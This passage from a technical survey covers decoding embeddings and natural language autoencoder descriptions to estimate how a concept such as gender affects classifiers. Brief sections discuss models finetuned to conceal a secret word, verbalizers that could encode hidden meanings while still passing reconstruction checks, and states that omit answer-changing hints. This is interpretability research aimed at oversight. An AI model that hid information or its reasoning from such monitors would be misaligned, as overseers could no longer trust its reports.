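| Gemma-3-12B | 71 | 87 | 94 | 78 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78 | 84 | 94 | 77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77 | 81 | 95 | 82 |

The subtracted word, "man", almost never appeared, although the closely related word "woman" appeared in 27% to 34% of descriptions. The last two columns are controls. The target was more common in descriptions that contained neither of the added words, which is evidence against the verbalizer writing "king" first and then drifting to "queen" by association. To test whether the state of "king" evokes "queen" without any arithmetic, Blasi Núñez and colleagues had the verbalizer describe that state alone and kept only the analogies for which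 the target never came up. The target still appeared at a rate of 77% to 82%, which is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to the altered vector.

This result is weaker evidence that a reader could tell what had changed. A description counts as a success if the target appears anywhere in it, and the published rates imply that 33% to 65% of descriptions contained both the starting word and the target. Someone who reads about both a king and a queen may not know which one the altered state encodes. The test also didn't check whether anything else in the description changed. It is mostly about geography rather than gender, since about 60% of its 30,176 analogies match cities with their countries or states and only 506 use family words.

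The results also depended on which token's state the researchers altered. When they altered the state at the last token of the prompt, a few tokens after the word, the target appeared in 87% of Llama's descriptions but in only 5% to 23% of the other three models' descriptions. This matters for longer texts because researchers often use the last token's state to represent everything before it.

### From one word to a whole text

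The state of a biography has to encode a profession, a school and a half-finished sentence as well as a gender, so a short description may leave the gender out. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. The model did better reading NLA descriptions of its own states than reading the text itself, with almost every wording of the question.

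Bazzani and Mossing also altered states in running text. For each of 58 concepts, they computed a direction from 64 pairs of passages and added it to Qwen3-8B's states at layer 12, at every token of ordinary web documents. A judge model then checked whether the NLA's description mentioned the concept. The standard NLA, which was trained on layer 24, detected the concept more reliably from the states at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24. A version that received 28 layers at once was more sensitive. The changes were strong, since the added vector was as long as a typical state at that layer. They also added a topic instead of replacing one value of a concept with another. A shift from "she" to "he" might be harder to detect.

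The biography experiments used averages over all tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that how well an NLA can describe an average depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. When models had learned to conceal a secret word, which shows up mainly at one token, the word faded from the NLA's descriptions as the researchers averaged over more tokens. Signs that a model had made up an answer became clearer with averaging until the window extended beyond the made-up passage. Gender may behave more like made-up answers, because pronouns recur throughout a biography. Training an NLA partly on averages of up to 256 tokens improved its detection of secret words and injected concepts in wide windows.

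Another option is to describe only the difference between the altered and the original state, $f(h) - h$. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did something similar with models finetuned to conceal a secret word, subtracting the original model's states from the finetuned model's. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the finetuned models. But "book" also appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen models that had a different secret, so a word in a single description may reflect the verbalizer's bias toward that word. Further training the verbalizer on differences raised the share of descriptions containing the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% with Gemma-3-12B, measured on models not used in that training.

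### Checking a description by the round trip

An NLA provides a check on its descriptions, much as vec2text can re-embed its guesses. The verbalizer describes the altered state $f(h)$, the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector, and the researcher compares that vector with $f(h)$. A much worse match than is usual for unaltered states suggests that the description has lost something, but it doesn't show which of the two networks failed. Vec2text has the advantage of checking its text with the real encoder, whereas the reconstructor is an approximation trained alongside the verbalizer.

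Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't report round-trip scores for their word arithmetic, but they did for the states of finetuned models. With Llama, reconstruction was worse the further finetuning had moved a state (correlation −0.74), while Qwen2.5-7B showed no relation (0.05). The check may therefore give a warning for one model but not another.

A good score doesn't guarantee that the description includes the flip. Suppose the altered state has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original. A description that missed the change of gender entirely, and from which the reconstructor recovered the original state exactly, would still score 0.95. Actual reconstructions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which could easily include a change of gender. It would be more informative to have the verbalizer describe both states, with descriptions $z$ and $z'$, and compute

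$$\cos\big(\mathrm{rec}(z') - \mathrm{rec}(z),\; f(h) - h\big).$$

A value near zero would suggest that the change was lost on the way through the text.

### A good score with the wrong words

Even a perfect round trip doesn't prove that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, gives a short proof. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "he" and "she" in every description, and its reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructed vectors would all be the same as before, so the score would be too, but a reader would get every gender wrong. If $\sigma$ is any reversible rewriting of the descriptions and ver is the verbalizer, then

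$$(\mathrm{rec} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{ver}) = \mathrm{rec} \circ \mathrm{ver}.$$

The proof shows only that this could happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. These tests would expose a code that depended on exact wording or order, but a consistent swap of two meanings would survive translation. The summaries used in the first stage of training make such a swap unlikely, but reinforcement learning doesn't reliably correct a bad start. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

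False details are a more ordinary problem. One of Bazzani and Mossing's texts is a notice about a Korean language program that mentions Cornell gift cards. The description correctly identifies a notice about a Korean program but places it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

In *natural language autoencoders*, its announcement of the method, Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this standard rewards identifying a state rather than explaining what it does. Their example is a description of a state as responding to words such as "sorry", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the vector, in which case the explanation would count as good even if the second part were false.

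Without running an experiment of their own, Šekrst and Geld reinterpret one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the subject, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closer. This fits their view that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Their objection matters less for whether a state now encodes a man, which is a question of identification, than for how the model uses that information.

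Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. A judge model read the NLA's description of a state from a conversation and had to pick the true account of that conversation from a list. With Qwen2.5-7B, the judge chose the true account over accounts of other conversations 86% of the time (chance is 50%). When the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed, it chose correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 56% when it read a description from the wrong conversation. A judge that read the conversation itself was almost always right. Results with Gemma-3-12B were somewhat better but still far below that. The test with altered copies is the more relevant one here because a biography and its flipped version are also nearly identical, although gender recurs more often than most facts.

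A state may also contain information that its description omits. In another test, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint that sometimes changed their answer. None of the more than 1,000 descriptions mentioned the hint. Yet a linear classifier trained on the same states ranked cases where the hint had caused the answer above the others 72% to 87% of the time.

Longer training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying how a model solved math problems after the first 100 of 500 training steps, even though reconstruction kept improving. They then trained for 50 extra steps with an added reward for accurate claims, assigned by a judge model. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate but somewhat less sensitive to injected concepts. When they used a reward of this kind throughout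 training, the descriptions became vague, with the Korean notice, for instance, described as coming from a "likely university setting".

### Editing the description to change the state

The reconstructor also makes it possible to go from text to an altered state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description from the carrot couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta = \mathrm{rec}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{rec}(z)$, and added it to the model's state at the line break:

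$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole state with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on this model's rhyme. Using the difference between the two reconstructions may work better because their shared errors cancel out.

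The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model might respond the same way if the state held only a representation of the instructions.

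The same procedure could produce a gender shift by changing "she" to "he" in the description of a biography's state. Like a shift computed from rule-edited biographies, this one might include less of the difference between men's and women's jobs. However, the reconstructor could have learned to associate gender with jobs from its training texts.

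## How much does decoding error distort an estimate of a concept's effect?

Decoding error can shrink an estimated concept effect, inflate it or reverse its sign. The biography studies report how the decoded text differs from the original, but they don't measure how much decoding error biases the estimate. The same amount of error can bias it a lot or not at all, because a classifier may ignore a changed license number but respond strongly to a changed specialty.

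### Splitting the estimate into three parts

For a single text, the obvious estimate of the effect is $m(s') - m(s)$, the change in the model's prediction from the original to the decoded counterfactual. We want $m(s^*) - m(s)$, where $s^*$ is the reference counterfactual. To break down the difference between the two, we can add and subtract the model's predictions for $s^*$ and for the text produced by passing $s^*$ through the encoder and decoder with no intervention.

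$$m(s') - m(s) = \underbrace{m(s^*) - m(s)}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{m(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(s^*))) - m(s^*)}_{\text{inversion error}} + \underbrace{m(s') - m(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(s^*)))}_{\text{intervention error}}$$

None of the biography studies uses this decomposition, but it follows from algebra and holds for any text and any model. The inversion error is zero if the decoder is perfect, and the intervention error is zero if the intervention lands exactly on the embedding of $s^*$. The decomposition doesn't fully separate the two sources of error, because a decoder that decodes altered vectors poorly also increases the intervention error.

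A classifier gives the lawyer's biography from the first example a 0.70 probability of "attorney" and gives the reference counterfactual 0.76. Suppose that decoding the reference counterfactual garbles the name of the law school and lowers the probability to 0.73, while the flipped vector decodes to a text that describes the job more vaguely and gets 0.65. The estimated effect is then −0.05, the sum of a true effect of 0.06, an inversion error of −0.03 and an intervention error of −0.08. Describing her as a man therefore appears to lower the probability of "attorney", although it actually raises it.

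Averaging over many biographies mostly cancels random errors. If decoding moved each prediction up or down by about 0.2 at random, the average over 10,000 biographies would be off by about $0.2/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.002$, although the estimate for any one biography would be nearly useless. Errors that tend to go the same way, such as those from a prior that favors nurses, remain in the average no matter how many biographies are included.

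Two published results come close to measuring the inversion error. Saillenfest decoded the embeddings of reference counterfactuals, with a BLEU of 78.68, but did not run a classifier on the output. Avitan and colleagues trained classifiers on reconstructions, which lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the published version, but measuring the inversion error requires a classifier trained on ordinary text and then run on the reconstructions. A loss of accuracy also doesn't show whether predictions for a given job went up or down.

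### Three ways to compare predictions

The naive estimate compares the decoded counterfactual with the original, so all of the decoder's habits count as part of the effect. Comparing it with the plain reconstruction instead removes some of them. Write $r(x) = m(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))) - m(x)$ for the amount by which decoding alone shifts the prediction for a text $x$. Then

$$m(s') - m(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(s))) = \text{true effect} + \big[r(s^*) - r(s)\big] + \text{intervention error}.$$

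The inversion error cancels if decoding shifts the predictions for $s$ and $s^*$ equally, even if the decoder is inaccurate. It doesn't cancel if, say, the decoder reproduces a female midwife faithfully but tends to turn a male midwife into a surgeon. The intervention error remains in either case.

A double flip compares two texts that both come from altered vectors. The first is the usual decoded counterfactual $s'$, and the second, $s''$, is made by encoding $s'$, flipping its vector back to the original gender, and decoding again. Since $s''$ should have the original gender and the same kind of decoding error as $s'$, the estimate of gender's effect is $m(s') - m(s'')$.

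The flipped vector has to be decoded into text and encoded again before it is flipped back. The mean shift, MiMiC and MUtE are all reversible, so flipping a vector there and back without decoding it in between gives the original vector, and $s''$ would be the plain reconstruction.

### Rewriting twice

The double flip adapts an idea from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. To find out how much a score depends on a property such as the answer's length or sentiment, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer, reversing that property and changing nothing else.

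GPT-4o changed other things anyway. It usually corrected typos, for instance, so a comparison between an original and its rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling. RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, and by then both texts are free of typos. For an answer $y$ that has the property, with $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ for a rewrite that removes it and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ for one that adds it, the estimate is

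$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the true effect under two assumptions.

1. The off-target changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes. GPT-4o must not fix more typos when it makes a review positive than when it makes one negative.
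2. The reward is a sum, $R = R_{\text{kept}}(w, z) + R_{\text{changed}}(\xi)$. Here $w$ is the property, $z$ is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and $\xi$ is everything that it may disturb.

If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the disturbed features after one and two rewrites, the expected difference is

$$R_{\text{kept}}(1,z) + \mathbb{E}\,R_{\text{changed}}(\xi_2) - R_{\text{kept}}(0,z) - \mathbb{E}\,R_{\text{changed}}(\xi_1).$$

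The two expectations are equal by the first assumption, so they cancel, leaving only the effect of $w$. The setup also assumes that every rewrite changes the property. Reber and colleagues offer the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can work in some circumstances.

Reber and colleagues' best test measures the effect of whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. The reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing its spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score didn't change. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the vowel's effect on this review's score at −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate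 became more negative as they added more typos, while the estimate from RATE, which uses two rewrites, stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues ran a similar test on a sentiment classifier with about 9,000 film reviews, varying the sample so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The classifier's true sensitivity to length doesn't depend on which reviews it is tested on. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly negative, and the plain difference between long and short reviews changed a lot. On several leading reward models, RATE also found much smaller effects of length than the plain difference did. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artifact of poor measurement.

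The method has trouble when a text has no clear value of the property. When GPT-4o was asked to reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it again, it returned a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A biography without pronouns could go wrong in the same way, since the second reversal would add a gender the original didn't indicate.

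Reber and colleagues did not decode any vectors, so using a double flip with an inversion model extends their method. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. Avitan and colleagues found that readability fell sharply when the subject changed from a woman to a man but not the other way around, which suggests that the damage depends on the direction. A sum is also a poor model of a probability, since a probability of 0.98 can't rise by 0.04. Working with log-odds instead would help with this second problem.

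The biggest worry is probably that decoding errors build up with each pass. Once a rewrite has fixed a text's typos, a second rewrite has little left to tidy, but an inversion model can drop one school from the text on the first pass and another on the second. $s''$ is then more damaged than $s'$, and their errors don't cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's average prediction is 0.50 on the original biographies and the true effect of the flip is 0.10. The intervention flips 80% of the texts, and decoding raises every prediction by 0.04. The decoded counterfactuals then average

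$$0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.62,$$

and the plain reconstructions average 0.54. The naive estimate is 0.12 and the baseline-corrected one is 0.08. Each is wrong by 0.02, so in this case the correction buys nothing by itself. The naive estimate looks respectable only because the decoder's shift partly makes up for the failed flips.

Dividing 0.08 by the flip rate of 0.8 gives the correct estimate, 0.10. Medical researchers make the same adjustment in trials where some patients never take the drug. The adjustment relies on two conditions.

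- Failed flips leave the concept unchanged. If they produce texts like "He received her BA", with half the effect of a full flip, the corrected difference is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.09$, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.11.
- Success is unrelated to the size of the effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 for the texts that flip and 0.30 for the texts that don't, which still averages 0.10. The corrected difference is $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.05, half the true value. This could easily happen if the biographies with the most signs of gender were both the hardest to flip and the ones where gender mattered most to the classifier.

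The flip rate in the formula is a share of texts, but Saillenfest's rates of .46 to .92 are shares of gendered words, so they can't replace it directly.

Suppose that altered vectors decode worse than natural ones, and that this extra error shifts predictions by a further 0.03. The decoded counterfactuals then average 0.65, while the plain reconstructions stay at 0.54 because their vectors are natural. The corrected difference is 0.11, and dividing by the flip rate of 0.8 gives about 0.14. If the true effect were zero, the same procedure would give an estimate of about 0.04. A lower flip rate would increase this error. At 0.46, the estimate would be 0.065.

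A double flip can avoid the problem, but it needs a different divisor. If the flip back also works 80% of the time, and never changes a text that already has the original gender, then 16% of the twice-flipped texts still have the target gender, compared with 80% of the once-flipped texts. The estimate therefore has to be divided by $0.80 - 0.16 = 0.64$. The table shows the results with and without the further 0.03.

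| Estimator | Every decoded text shifts by 0.04 | Texts from altered vectors shift by 0.07 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive difference | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Difference from the plain reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The same, divided by 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Double flip divided by 0.64, if errors don't build up | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Double flip divided by 0.64, if each pass adds the full shift | 0.04 | −0.01 |

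The double flip is the only one of these estimates that is correct in both columns if errors don't build up, but it is the worst of the corrected estimates if they build up fully. Reconstructing a text twice with no intervention and comparing the two results would give some idea of which case applies.

### Leaving out the text

A researcher can avoid decoding error altogether by not decoding. If the model under study is a classifier $g$ on top of the encoder, so that $m(s) = g(\mathrm{enc}(s))$, the altered vector can go straight into $g$:

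$$g\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big) - g\big(\mathrm{enc}(s)\big) = \text{true effect} + \Big[g\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big) - g\big(\mathrm{enc}(s^*)\big)\Big].$$

Only an intervention error is left, and no decoder can add to it.

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, worked with representations because they considered realistic counterfactual text too hard to generate automatically at the time. Their method is more elaborate than the formula above. They trained a second copy of BERT so that its output no longer predicts the concept, and added a training task to make it retain another concept correlated with the first. They then trained a new classifier on this copy and compared its predictions with those of the original classifier.

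The method was tested on sentences built from templates, each describing a person in one of five moods. Changing the name and pronouns gives an exact counterfactual for gender or race, so the true effect is known. The effect is the sum of the absolute changes in the five mood probabilities, averaged over sentences. The concept was unrelated to mood in the balanced data and strongly correlated with it in the biased data. The comparison method was INLP, an erasure method that trains one linear classifier after another.

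| Concept and training data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, biased | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, biased | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

Feder and colleagues call this a success, since CausaLM is never off by more than 0.039 on gender or race. That is fair for the larger effects, but the estimate for race in the balanced data is three times the true value. Absolute changes can't cancel, so even random noise in the predictions pushes an estimate up. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because CausaLM removes a concept while the true effect comes from swapping it. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP's large overestimates may arise because it erases correlated information along with the concept, which would be an intervention error that involves no decoder.

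In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) do use the same classifier for both vectors. They split a BERT vector into a part that carries linear information about the concept and a part that doesn't. They keep the second part and use it to predict a replacement for the first, with a linear regression fitted to texts that have the target value. In the earlier toy example, where the two coordinates are uncorrelated, this would move every source vector's first coordinate to the target mean of −1.

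They tested it on an extended version of the mood sentences. They measured the effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, again averaged over sentences.

| Concept and training data | Effect with real edited text | Effect with altered vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, biased | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, biased | 0.192 | 0.211 |

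The estimates are 10% to 24% too high when the training data is biased. When it is balanced, they miss almost all of the change that real edits cause. Lemberger and Saillenfest expected an estimate near zero in the balanced case because the classifier had no reason to learn to use gender. That's reasonable if the 0.159 change from real edits is mostly noise from swapping one name for another, which a measure of absolute changes would count in full. But it also means that editing a sentence changed its vector in ways the intervention didn't reproduce.

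They argue that the method also works well for individual sentences. The estimated and true effects of gender had a correlation above 0.75 in a subset containing 66% of the sentences.

That correlation is weak evidence because the subset contains the sentences whose altered vectors gave predictions closest to those for the real edits. Choosing the subset requires the predictions for the real edits, which are unavailable when someone needs the method.

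The same approach also gives a quick audit of a biography classifier without generating any text. Among the male interior designers whom the classifier labeled correctly after their vectors were changed to female, it had labeled 38% as architects before the change.

Often, though, the model can't accept the altered vector. A commercial model may take only text. RoBERTa can't take a GTR vector as input, and a network that uses a separate hidden state for every token can't work from their average. A study of how recruiters respond to a biography also needs text, since the recruiters have to read it. A researcher could train a new classifier on GTR vectors, but would then learn about that classifier rather than the one in use.

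### Checking against human edits

Template sentences are an easy test because the person's gender is in one or two words. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a harder test, *CEBaB*, from 2,299 real restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite the reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five other people labeled each text and rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the one the editor intended.

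One of their simplified examples is a four-star review that praises the lobster and decor but complains of a rude waiter. In a second version, the lobster is terrible and the review has two stars. The difference between a model's predictions for the two reviews directly measures the effect of food quality on that model.

Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their altered vectors with these human edits. The table shows the average change in predicted stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

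| Aspect | Human edits | Altered vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

They describe the two columns as well aligned. The aspects are in the same order, but the effect of service is nearly 50% too large. One likely reason is that restaurants with good service tend to have good food too, so moving a vector toward good service also moves it somewhat toward praise for the food. Decoding these vectors perfectly would not remove the error.

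Effects on individual reviews are even harder to estimate. On a measure of whether the estimated effect points in the right direction, where lower is better, random guesses scored 1.00 and the altered vectors scored 0.87. A simple baseline from Abraham and colleagues scored 0.83. It looks for another real review with the desired labels for all four aspects and uses the model's prediction for that review. In the original study, this baseline matched or beat every explanation method, including CausaLM and INLP, which are also limited to estimating what happens when an aspect is no longer mentioned. The altered vectors did better than the baseline on a measure that includes the size of the effect, scoring 0.71 against the baseline's 0.81.

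None of the decoding studies described so far compares a model's predictions on decoded text with its predictions on human-written counterfactuals, so they leave the size of the bias from decoding unmeasured. CEBaB would be a good dataset for measuring it, because it supplies both $s$ and $s^*$. One could calculate every term in the decomposition by encoding both, flipping the vector of $s$, decoding all three vectors and running a classifier on the results.

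The human edits are an imperfect standard because many of them changed much of the wording, so some of the "true" effect comes from the editor's style. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model write both versions without randomness. Their benchmark provides true effects for single texts as well as averages. However, these are total effects, so an intervention that correctly changed only the concept would appear wrong.

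### A causal conclusion from decoded text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control*, rely on decoded vectors to draw causal conclusions about events in stories rather than about a model's predictions. In one story, Denise plays Pokémon Go while crossing a street, is nearly hit by a car, and decides to play only on the sidewalk. They test whether an event caused the ending by trying to construct what would have happened without it.

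1. Retrieve similar stories from a large collection and keep two to five in which the suspected cause doesn't happen.
2. Embed the events leading up to that point, and find weights with which the retrieved stories add up to something close to the original story.
3. Apply the same weights to the embeddings of the retrieved stories' endings. This gives one blended vector.
4. Decode the blend with vec2text, using ten corrections and a beam of four.
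5. Ask GPT-3.5 whether the original ending occurs in the decoded text. If it does, the ending would have happened anyway, and the suspected event was not its cause.

The decoded endings are rough. In one, a mom and dad drink coffee with a tired little mouse, and then "the child felt better". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes can't make sense of the text and that inversion is prone to error. They word the prompt so that GPT-3.5 fills in the gaps, and they describe its tendency to hallucinate as helpful here.

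| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, asked directly | 0.205 | 0.846 | 0.330 |
| COLA, an earlier causal method | 0.244 | 0.864 | 0.380 |
| Decoded blend | 0.266 | 0.750 | 0.393 |

Precision is the share of reported causes that are real, so nearly three in four of the causes reported by even the best method were false. Its F1 exceeds COLA's by 0.013, measured on only 70 stories. Its lead over GPT-4-turbo is larger, but Wang and colleagues had picked those 70 stories out of 340 because GPT-4-turbo reported at least three false causes for each.

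Decoding errors could affect these verdicts in either direction. An event can wrongly look like a cause if vec2text drops the original ending from a blend that contained it, and a real cause can be missed if GPT-3.5 wrongly detects the ending in a garbled text. The comparison doesn't include a version that skips the decoder and measures how close the blended vector is to the embedding of the actual ending, so we can't tell whether decoding helped.

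### Controls for a careful study

Most of the uncertainty about effects estimated from decoded text comes from comparisons that studies leave out, and most of these would take little work to add. A careful study would report the following comparisons.

- The model's average prediction for the originals, the plain reconstructions, the reference counterfactuals, the decoded reference counterfactuals and the decoded counterfactuals. These five numbers give all three terms of the decomposition. For a concept that no rule can edit, people could write references for a sample of the texts.
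- The share of texts that flipped completely, the share with mixed signals and the share that didn't flip. An average over gendered words can't replace these when correcting for failed flips.
- Separate results for each direction, since the damage may differ between them.
- Predictions after a second plain reconstruction, to show whether errors build up enough to spoil a double flip.
- A planted correlation like the one in RATE. Adding typos only to women's biographies shouldn't change the estimated effect of gender, so any change is bias.
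- The result from a matched real text, as in CEBaB. A decoded counterfactual that predicts the effect less well than another person's biography isn't worth decoding.
- Signed effects as well as absolute ones, with confidence intervals that treat each original biography and everything decoded from it as one unit.
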